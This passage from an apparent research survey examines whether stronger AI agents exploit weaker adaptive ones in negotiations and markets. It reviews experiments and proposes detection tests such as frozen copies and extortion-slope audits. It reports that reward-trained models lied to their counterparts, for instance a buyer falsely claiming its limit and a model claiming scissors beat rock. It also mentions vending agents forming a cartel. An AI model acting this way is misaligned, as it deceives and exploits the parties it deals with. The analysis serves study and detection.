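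A company could also add labels after training, for example by giving an agent that learned to cooperate without them a list of the suppliers that use simple bots. The ablation gives no reason to expect that this would make the agent less cooperative with its equals or fairer to the bots. Keeping labels out of training may help strong agents cooperate, but it does not protect weak ones.

### A language model trained to bargain

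Language models pick up habits from human text, including some politeness and willingness to compromise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested what happens to those habits when a model is rewarded only for its own gain. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products from a seller that ran on the same model without this training.

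The buyer has a secret budget and the seller has a secret cost. The surplus is the budget minus the cost, and the buyer's reward is the share of the surplus it captures. Paying the full budget earns 0, and paying only the seller's cost earns 1. If there is no deal, the reward is 0. Offering more than the budget or breaking the required format ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The researchers used 802 products for training and held back another 128 for testing.

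Liu and colleagues describe four phases:

- In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Before training, it had opened close to its budget.
- From 12 to 20, its offers were so low that the seller kept walking away. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the reward stopped rising.
- From 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and made more deals.
- From 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but deals held at about 90%. The conversations became longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion.

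In one test, the product had a list price of $70 and the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30, after telling the seller it could go no higher. That was false, but the reward did not penalize lying to the seller.

The table below shows the average reward in the tests. GPT-5.4 was a leading OpenAI model at the time, and Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters.

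| Buyer | Seller as in training | GPT-5.4 as seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

The buyer's gains came largely from the seller. Against the seller it had trained with, the trained buyer reached a deal in 92% of negotiations and took 84% of the surplus from those deals, leaving the seller about 15% of the total available surplus. As the buyer, GPT-5.4 closed just as many deals but left the seller about 52%. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer still earned the most, but some of the surplus was lost because a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 9% when GPT-5.4 was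 also the buyer.

A company choosing a buyer by this table would pick the trained model, so the selection argument applies. The result is weaker evidence that the model learned to steer a learner, because the seller's weights never changed and each negotiation was a separate game. The seller could still adapt within a conversation, and the buyer may have used its longer conversations to take advantage of that. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the buyer against a seller that couldn't adapt, so better bargaining alone could explain the scores.

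In the experiment, only the seller's ability to walk away limited the buyer's demands. No later deal depended on how the buyer treated the seller, so it took whatever the seller would accept. In the repeated games, a partner could also punish greed in the next round.

### Training two language models against each other

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used games with several rounds, so a partner can respond to earlier behaviour. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with neutral letters for the moves and the game's name left out. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide items without talking.

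The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and then the two divide ten coins. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they are honest and always give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, each earns an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins evenly and each averages 27.5. After each round, both players see the hands and the proposals, so they can tell whether the other lied.

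Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy only for its own payoff. They used GRPO, which compares a model's attempts with one another and reinforces the better ones. Every model ended up greedy in every game, although all of them had been more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma before training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models truthfully told each other their hands but still asked for all the coins.

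This matches the result for the small networks that trained only against each other. A language model's cooperative habits delayed that result but did not prevent it. Adding earlier versions of the model as training partners didn't help either.

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap kept growing. It sometimes lied about the rules. For example, if it held scissors and the other model held rock, it might claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with low reasoning effort, accepted such claims. The averages come from three seeds. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

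Believing that scissors beat rock is a weakness that has little to do with learning. GPT-OSS-120B could see the earlier rounds and might have adapted to them, but the experiment doesn't show whether the small model exploited this adaptation or only the larger model's gullibility. It does show that size alone is poor protection against an opponent that can practise. The small model had many training games against an unchanging target, much like the exploiter that Weis and colleagues trained.

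### Rewarding reciprocity

Piche and colleagues also adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the alternatives. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the action's advantage for the other player multiplied by the sum of the agent's own recent advantages. This term reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well and actions that hurt the other player when it has been doing badly, so the agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

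The following table shows average payoffs per round when the "reciprocal" agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way, played against other players. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and generous players follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are trained models, and the generous ones learned from the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
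| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Generous with greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Reciprocal with greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Reciprocal with generous | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The reciprocal agents did much better when paired with each other than greedy agents did when paired with each other, and greedy agents could take little from them. When Piche and colleagues fixed a reciprocal agent's weights and trained a new self-interested model against it in Trust-and-Split, the new model learned to cooperate. The same kind of training had taught a model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, so the outcome depended on the fixed partner's strategy.

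The last row is less encouraging for weaker agents. In Trust-and-Split, a generous model averaged 49.9 with another generous model but only 37.1 with a reciprocal one, which kept 44.9. The greedy models hurt it far more, but training meant to produce fair behaviour still produced agents that took more from a partner that didn't push back.

The method is also not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and Olmo 3, a model from another family, began producing malformed text in all three of its runs with the settings used for Qwen. Piche and colleagues tested robustness against particular opponents and have no worst-case guarantee.

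Advantage Alignment also faces a practical obstacle. During training, it needs the other player's payoffs as well as the agent's own, although the finished agent doesn't need the other player's. A laboratory that trains both sides knows these payoffs, but a manufacturer that trains its purchasing agent on dealings with real suppliers doesn't know what each deal was worth to the supplier. It would have to simulate suppliers or estimate their profits. Ordinary self-interested training against a fixed model requires knowing only how much the manufacturer saved, and this kind of training taught the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to lie about which hand had won.

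## Do stronger models already exploit weaker ones in negotiations and markets?

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against one particular seller. Most companies that let a language model negotiate prompt a general-purpose model instead of training one for the job. In experiments with such models, the stronger ones usually get better terms, but much of the evidence has simpler explanations than one model steering the other's adaptation.

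### A market among colleagues

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco in December 2025 to trade real belongings through AI agents, and gave each a budget of $100. Its Claude model interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with the employees.

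Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same items. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus runs decided which goods really changed hands, and the agents in that run closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

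The next table gives the main comparisons. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model made no difference.

| Comparison | Opus relative to Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other | $3.64 more per item | 0.011 |
| Sellers in all 782 deals, adjusted for the item and the buyer's model | $2.68 more per item | 0.030 |
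| Buyers in all 782 deals, adjusted for the item and the seller's model | $2.45 less per item | 0.015 |
| Deals per person in the mixed runs | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold in the mixed runs | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |

The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model gained its user roughly an eighth of the price on each deal, whether buying or selling. In the real run, each person made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, a person with Haiku would end up about $14 worse off than a person with Opus, not counting missed deals.

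The agents chose their own trading partners, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities. If so, the adjusted estimates would overstate how much better they haggled.

Two items that were each sold by both models show how the gaps arose. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers competed for it, and it sold for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer negotiate it down to $35. A broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent also ran on Opus, and it announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

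In these cases, a seller can do well without modeling how buyers adapt if it opens with a higher price, has a second bidder, or faces a buyer that reveals its budget.

### Did the losers notice?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

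The ratings support this, but a price can look fair to someone who doesn't know what a better agent would have got. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four runs, which gave them something to compare. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic couldn't distinguish that split from chance, but even if 61% of people really preferred their Opus results, it would take well over a hundred participants to show it reliably.

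The disadvantage seems to have been hard to see from a single deal. Some people may have sensed it when they saw the results side by side, a comparison that owners in a real market don't get.

### Trading books instead of money

In September 2026 Anthropic published a sequel, *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like better. After the chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

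The company then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The French technology site Clubic gives some of the results in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless. The other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than the others, whereas agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents on Haiku. The score runs from 0 to 1, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* in the Swedish business publication Realtid.

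The 0.12 gain is weaker evidence of exploitation than the dollar figures from Project Deal. Both people in a book swap can end up with a book they prefer, so an Opus agent's better score may not have left anyone worse off. Clubic also reports that the score uses a ranking made by Claude. That ranking matches the owner's only moderately well, so part of the gain may have meant little to the owner.

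Instructions had little effect in Project Deal either. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could easily have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for an aggressive agent didn't pay less.

Other experiments found that the prompt matters a lot. Michelle Vaccaro's competition, with more than 180,000 negotiations, pitted prompts written by 286 people against each other, and its results suggest that prompt strategy was a central driver of outcomes. Realtid reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently beat cold, ruthless ones in that competition. The two sets of results are compatible if telling an agent to be tough changes its tone more than its strategy. They suggest that a lack of ruthlessness isn't what keeps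 these agents from taking more.

### Bigger gaps between models, bigger gaps in results

The Anthropic experiments compared two models from one company, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The games were dividing up items, bargaining over a treaty, and participatory budgeting, in which a group decides together which projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and by how much reasoning a model could do before it replied. They also varied the number of agents, up to ten, and how much the agents' interests conflicted.

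Pairings with more capable models created more total value, but the stronger agent took more from the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues report that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models. A company that upgrades its agent may therefore increase the total gains and still leave its trading partner worse off. The effect varied by game, and treaty bargaining was the least sensitive to gaps in capability.

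"Exploitative" here describes how the agents divided the gains, not how the stronger one got its share. If strong models won by working out during play how their counterpart adapts, more reasoning ought to help them. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not reliably lead to better bargains. This evidence is indirect, since models can use extra reasoning for many things, but it fits better with strong models relying on good habits they already have than with them devising a plan for each opponent.

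Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied AI agents negotiating consumer purchases. They compiled 100 real products, including electronics, cars and homes, and used 50 in the experiments. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had GPT-4o estimate. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and had to get the lowest price it could. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

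OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and GPT-3.5 worst, but o3 was not the most profitable seller because it lost too many sales. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5 by combining decent margins with a high rate of deals. In a separate test of six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and held prices better as sellers.

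### Provider and role

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that a more capable model does not reliably beat a weaker one from a different company, although the results above suggest that the more capable model wins. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen).

In each negotiation, a seller produces an item for 30 and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller thinks both are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and if they don't agree, both get nothing. When demand is high, the best contract is for 80 units and leaves about 2,160 in profit to divide, so a share ten percentage points larger is worth about 216 more.

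Liang and Xu compared the agents with the theoretical solution for perfectly rational players, who would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The agents took 2.98 rounds, but they agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. Better models created more value, with the three flagship models capturing 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest tier 91.0%.

The division of that surplus depended more on which company built the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When flagships from different companies negotiated, swapping their roles as buyer and seller moved the division by 7 to 18 points. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was highly capable but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other flagships. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as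 a seller and 67% as a buyer.

A capable model can therefore be a poor bargainer in a particular role. Qwen sellers give away most of the surplus even to Qwen buyers, so the flagship's 27% probably reflects how it sells more than its opponents' skill. The study did not include Claude, so it cannot be compared directly with Project Deal.

The prompt mattered even more than the provider. Both agents knew each other's discount factor, which sets how much a payoff shrinks with each round of delay. These factors accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. An owner can choose its agent's factor freely, and may tell the agent to act as if the business were more patient than it is. The other side then responds to the announced patience. This resembles the optimiser's commitment in the theory of no-regret learning, except that the owner makes the commitment and the agent only has to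 follow it.

### Does a weak agent lose more to a strong one?

If a strong agent exploits a specific weakness in a weaker one, the weaker agent should lose more to the strong agent than to one of its own strength. Several of the experiments include this comparison, although the researchers didn't design them for it.

Liang and Xu paired two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. The next table shows the buyer's share of the surplus. They reported three of the shares, and the fourth follows from their statement that swapping the models' roles as buyer and seller moves the split by roughly 17 points.

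| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | about 52% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Upgrading the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raises its share by about 10 points against the weak seller, compared with less than 3 points against the strong one.

Project Deal shows a similar pattern. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. Some of this $5.55 difference may exist because the Haiku buyers bought different items. After adjusting for the item, Anthropic estimated that the buyer's model changed the price by $2.45.

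Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for their weakest seller, GPT-3.5. The best buyer's average discount from it was only 2.6 percentage points larger than the worst buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller. As a seller, GPT-3.5 apparently conceded so readily that the buyer's skill made little difference. Most of its loss would have occurred with almost any buyer.

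The result for the two OpenAI models is the better guide to present systems because those models are newer. But either explanation could account for the 10-point gap. The buyer may have learned how GPT-5-mini reacts to refusals. It may also just push harder against every opponent, and earn more from GPT-5-mini because that model gives in to pressure and GPT-5.2 does not.

### Losses without a clever opponent

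Weak agents also lose money through mistakes that no opponent provokes. In the experiment by Liang and Xu, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagships. Every model was told to reject such contracts and had the numbers it needed to recognise them.

Zhu and colleagues saw buyers exceed their budgets, sellers accept less than the wholesale cost, and buyers pay more than the retail price. The lowest budget they gave buyers was 20% below the wholesale cost, so any sale at that budget had to violate one side's limit. GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had above-average deal rates at every budget level, including that one, so their high deal rates partly reflect a failure to refuse bad deals.

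Buyers with large budgets also settled earlier and for smaller discounts, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. The budget figure in the buyer's own prompt seems to have made the model more willing to accept a higher price, whether or not the seller discovered it, so this effect can't be attributed to a rival agent either.

An agent can fail even without a rival. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that Claude was given $1,000 to run a vending kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

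Comparisons of average prices in the other results don't separate these errors from other causes. If a weak seller accepts a ruinous contract one time in five, a strong buyer will show a large advantage over it even without a plan. Errors don't explain everything, since Liang and Xu's flagship models never accepted such a contract and their results against one another still differed by provider. But errors likely explain much of the gap in studies that include very weak models.

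### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of learning-aware play by giving agents accurate information about the other side and checking whether it helped them.

Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the purchase of a car, with 100 negotiations per condition. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty, and each agent had its own private, randomly drawn weights for them. The researchers scored each agent's result from 0, the point at which it should walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a list ranking the other side's priorities.

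| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Information about the seller hardly helped the buyer. Information about the buyer did not help the seller and seems to have hurt it. The seller's score fell by 0.044 while the buyer's rose by 0.069, but the seller's loss is less than twice its margin of statistical error, so the harm is uncertain. More negotiations also failed when only the seller was informed. If the scores cover only agreed deals, as in the paper's second experiment, counting each failure as 0 would eliminate the buyer's gain and lower the seller's score from 0.39 to 0.31.

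The agents had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues extracted the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning and found that, by the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with over 70% accuracy. But the agents used this knowledge poorly. A good negotiator who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior will offer it in exchange for a higher price, but the informed sellers mostly offered it without trading it for a higher price. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior received almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

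The final price depended only weakly on how much either side cared about the price, and the first price proposed predicted it much better. Negotiation researchers call the influence of an opening number anchoring. It could explain the ruby result in Project Deal, where Opus opened at $60 and Haiku at $40. It also fits the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained, which first learned to open much lower.

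Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making agents state, before each offer, one thing they would concede and one thing they wanted in return. The individual offers looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

Learning-aware play requires more than this. The agent would have to learn how the other side adapts, without being told in a prompt, and then accept early losses for later gains. A model that can't turn a given list of priorities into a profitable trade seems unlikely to manage that. But the study is limited evidence for this, because the negotiators were copies of the same model rather than a strong model facing a weak one. The priorities were also fixed, so neither side was learning anything that the other could steer. And the generous selling may be specific to the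 Qwen family, where Liang and Xu observed the same pattern, although Cosentino and colleagues also replicated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a model from another company.

Results from simpler games look different. Cosentino and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier AI systems maintain sophisticated models of their opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. In that game, a player who correctly predicts the opponent's move immediately knows the best reply, such as paper against rock. In a negotiation, a player with a correct prediction would still have to work out what to ask for, when to ask and how long to hold out.

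### What would separate steering from better bargaining?

Strong models would get better prices whether they bargained better or used learning-aware play, so more price comparisons won't show which is responsible. A study that could tell them apart would need three features.

- *A frozen copy.* The strong agent must face both the ordinary weak agent and its frozen copy.
- *Something to gain from patience.* The same two agents must deal with each other often enough, or over enough rounds, for an early sacrifice to pay. Each side also has to carry a record of earlier rounds into later ones.
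- *A comparison of the strong agent's own behaviour in the two cases.* An agent that takes adaptation into account should play differently when there is none to steer, for instance by not refusing good early offers.

The last feature is easy to overlook. Suppose a seller opens with a high price with every buyer, because its training data were full of advice to do so. It will earn more from a buyer whose offers drift towards the opening price than from a frozen copy whose offers ignore it. The test with the frozen copy would correctly show that the buyer's adaptation is exploitable, even though the seller has worked out nothing about this buyer. Only a change in the seller's own behaviour would be evidence that it had worked something out.

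The next table lists what each group of researchers varied and how long the same two agents dealt with each other.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Dealings between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | The model behind each agent | Haggling over one-off items |
| Project Swap | The model and the instructions | Swaps of single books |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model on each side, the buyer's budget | Up to 30 rounds over one product |
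| Zhang and colleagues | Capability, reasoning, number of agents, degree of competition | Several turns in one game |
| Liang and Xu | The models, patience, the buyer's demand, the use of free text | Up to 10 rounds over one contract |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Who knows the other side's priorities, a template for offers | One car purchase |

None of these studies varied whether the weaker agent could adapt, and none had the same pair of agents make a long series of deals, so they can't show whether a strong model was learning-aware.

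Liang and Xu came closest to varying how agents influence each other when they reran the experiment without free text, leaving only numerical offers. The buyer's share with GPT-5-mini on both sides rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted towards the seller. Free text evidently changes what the other side accepts. But removing it takes away persuasion, bluffing and useful information together, and the agents could still react to each other's offers.

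This setup would be easy to extend. The same buyer and seller could negotiate thirty contracts in a row with the full record in both prompts. In a second version, the seller's prompt would omit the record, so the seller would treat each contract as the first. In the first version, a learning-aware buyer should reject acceptable contracts early on to teach the seller to offer more. In the second, it should stop doing so once it notices that the seller doesn't remember.

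Markets that run for many days involve repeated dealings, unlike one-off negotiations. Bichler and colleagues' language-model sellers come closest to this, though the source of their profits is just as unclear. Futurism links to a report that AI systems running vending machines formed a cartel after being told to maximise profits at all costs. A cartel would show that such agents can coordinate over time, but it takes its profits from customers, so it isn't evidence that one machine's agent exploited another's learning.

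## How could exploitation of an adaptive system be detected?

The owner of an exploited system usually sees only that system's own results, and those may be improving. As the system adapts to an extorting agent, it earns more and more, but its log doesn't show that it would have earned even more with a fair partner.

The same thing happens to people. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes games in which one participant had more power than the partners. In one version, the researchers classified 13 of the 29 powerful players as extortioners. The extortioners' partners cooperated slightly more often than the partners of the other 16, although that difference could be chance. But they earned 16.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for the other partners. Cooperation rates alone would not have revealed the exploitation. The researchers could see the 6-cent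 loss only because they also had groups without an extortioner. The owners in Anthropic's Project Deal who did not notice their disadvantage had no such comparison when they rated their deals.

### Running the agent against a frozen copy

The most direct test has the strong agent interact with the weaker system as usual and, separately, with a frozen copy of it. Suppose the two play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The weaker system starts by cooperating at random in half the rounds, then learns its best response. The next table shows the average payoffs with three partners. Each cell gives the partner's average, then the weaker system's.

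| Partner | Weaker system frozen at 50% cooperation | Weaker system after adapting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorting agent | 2.56, 1.52 | 3.73, 1.91 | +1.17, +0.39 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25, 2.25 | 3.00, 3.00 | +0.75, +0.75 |
| Always defects | 3.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | −2.00, +0.50 |

The weaker system gains by adapting in every row, so checking only whether it gained would clear all three partners. Checking only whether the partner profited from the adaptation would flag tit-for-tat along with the extorting agent. The tester has to compare how much each side's payoff changes, because the extorting agent collects three quarters of what the adaptation adds, while tit-for-tat collects half.

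The tester should copy the weaker system before it first meets the extorting agent. After months of dealing with that agent, the weaker system already cooperates in every round, and so does a copy made then. An agent that follows four fixed probabilities would earn 3.73 per round against both, so the test would find no difference. An agent that noticed the copy never reacts could defect every time and earn 5.00, so it would seem to do worse against the live system.

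A tester can freeze a system that learns through its weights simply by keeping an old copy of them. In-context adaptation is harder to switch off, because a negotiator without any history doesn't know the last offer. A tester could keep the current conversation but replace the record of earlier deals with one from a different partner. The model would then negotiate normally, but nothing the agent did in one deal could affect the next. No one appears to have published a test of this kind with language models.

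A frozen-copy test would also need many runs. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues studied, 100 negotiations per condition were too few to settle whether knowing the buyer's priorities hurt the seller. The test would need at least 200 in each arm to detect an effect of that size reliably.

### Estimating the slope between the two sides' gains

Extortion holds the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio, which a tester can measure. The tester has the agent play several scripted counterparts that cooperate at different rates, subtracts 1, the payoff when neither side cooperates, from both sides' average payoffs, and plots the agent's gain against the counterpart's. The points lie on a line with slope 3 for the extorting agent with factor 3, and slope 1 for tit-for-tat.

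*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting extortion that needs only a log of the moves. The method calculates how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, then finds the extortion strategy closest to those four frequencies. This gives an estimated extortion factor and an error that measures how far the frequencies are from that strategy.

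In a tournament of 204 strategies, the method estimated a factor of 3.0022, with almost no error, for a strategy programmed with factor 3. The estimated factor is meaningful only when the error is small. For "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, the method estimated a factor of 16 with an error of 1.24. That factor is meaningless because the strategy doesn't hold the two scores in any fixed ratio.

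The approach also works on learned strategies. Meulemans and colleagues found that their agents' strategies closely fit the extortion family, while random strategies did not. They didn't expect an exact match, because the formulas assume an endless game in which later rounds count as much as earlier ones, whereas their agents had trained with slightly discounted payoffs.

The main practical difficulty is that the method needs many rounds. When Knight and colleagues first checked it, they used matches of 2,000 rounds and repeated each one 60 times. They also show a single 20-round match by an agent with factor 2. This agent should cooperate half the time after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected, but it did so only once in five chances. The two gains in that match were 1.55 and 0.80, a ratio of 1.94, which is close to the true factor mostly by luck. If the agent with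 factor 3 played a full cooperator for 20 rounds, random variation alone would put the measured ratio between about 1.5 and about 10 in two thirds of matches, and outside that range in the rest. With 2,000 rounds, two thirds of matches would give a ratio between 2.8 and 3.3.

Experiments with people fall in between. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, volunteers played 60 rounds against computer programs, the harshest of which also had an extortion factor of 3. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) re-analyses the data and describes the relation between the two players' payoffs as approximately linear.

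Successful extortion also removes some of the evidence. If the counterpart always cooperates, the log contains no example of how the agent responds to a defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the agent's overall cooperation rate. For the agent with factor 3, this would lower the estimated factor to about 2.4 and raise the error to about 0.4, making the agent look less like an extortioner. A tester with scripted counterparts can avoid this by having them defect occasionally, but an owner who has only the live log cannot.

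The slope test also misses treatment worse than extortion. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the shaper gained 2.96 over mutual defection while the learner lost 0.90. This makes the slope negative, so a tester who looked only for slopes well above 1 would miss the shaper. Any loss to the learner relative to mutual defection should count as a warning by itself.

When two sides haggle over the price of a single item, the surplus is fixed, so every dollar one side gains comes from the other, and the slope is −1 however fairly they divide it. The slope test is informative only where cooperation increases the total, as in a long supply relationship in which both sides can invest or hold back.

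### Looking for generosity that fades

The shaper in that experiment cooperated often at first and withdrew its cooperation in stages. An owner could look for this pattern by tracking, week by week, the share of its system's cooperative moves that the partner reciprocated. A hundred cooperative moves are enough to estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 3% would be hard to miss. But the owner has to keep the record across interactions.

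A partner that repays less and less while the owner's system keeps cooperating as before is suspicious. Generosity can also fade for innocent reasons. A vendor's introductory discount, for example, ends on a date that everyone knows, and two naive learners that slide into mutual defection withdraw their cooperation together over time.

The test misses agents that were never generous. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) shows that even when a game can end, an extortioner is never the first to cooperate. As its counterpart learns to cooperate, the extortioner cooperates more too. The manufacturer's purchasing agent also begins harshly, by refusing to buy. Both agents seem to become friendlier over time, which is the opposite of what the test looks for.

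### Measuring the weaker side's regret

High regret in the owner's system may be a sign that something is wrong, and auditors can estimate regret from logs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the most developed method, which was designed to catch sellers whose algorithms keep prices above the competitive level.

For the audit, the pricing algorithm must choose prices with some randomness while in use and record the probability of each. If it charges $4 on a random tenth of days, for instance, the auditor can multiply its earnings on those days by ten to estimate what charging $4 every day would have earned. The auditor uses these estimates to calculate the seller's swap regret. Since the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, it tries every plausible cost and passes the seller if regret is low at any of them. An owner auditing its own system knows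 its costs and can skip that step.

This audit would not work on the supplier's current bot. The bot follows a fixed formula, so its log has no information about the prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues show that a good pricing algorithm can be modified to collect this missing data with little loss of profit.

Low measured regret over a few weeks may only mean that the log is too short. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds an error margin to the estimated regret before comparing it with the limit, so a seller with too little data cannot pass. An owner looking for exploitation should do the same.

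High regret can be a sign of either collusion or exploitation. Colluding sellers have regret because each could earn more by undercutting the others, but they still do well. An exploited seller has regret and earns little, so the owner has to check profit as well as regret to tell the two cases apart.

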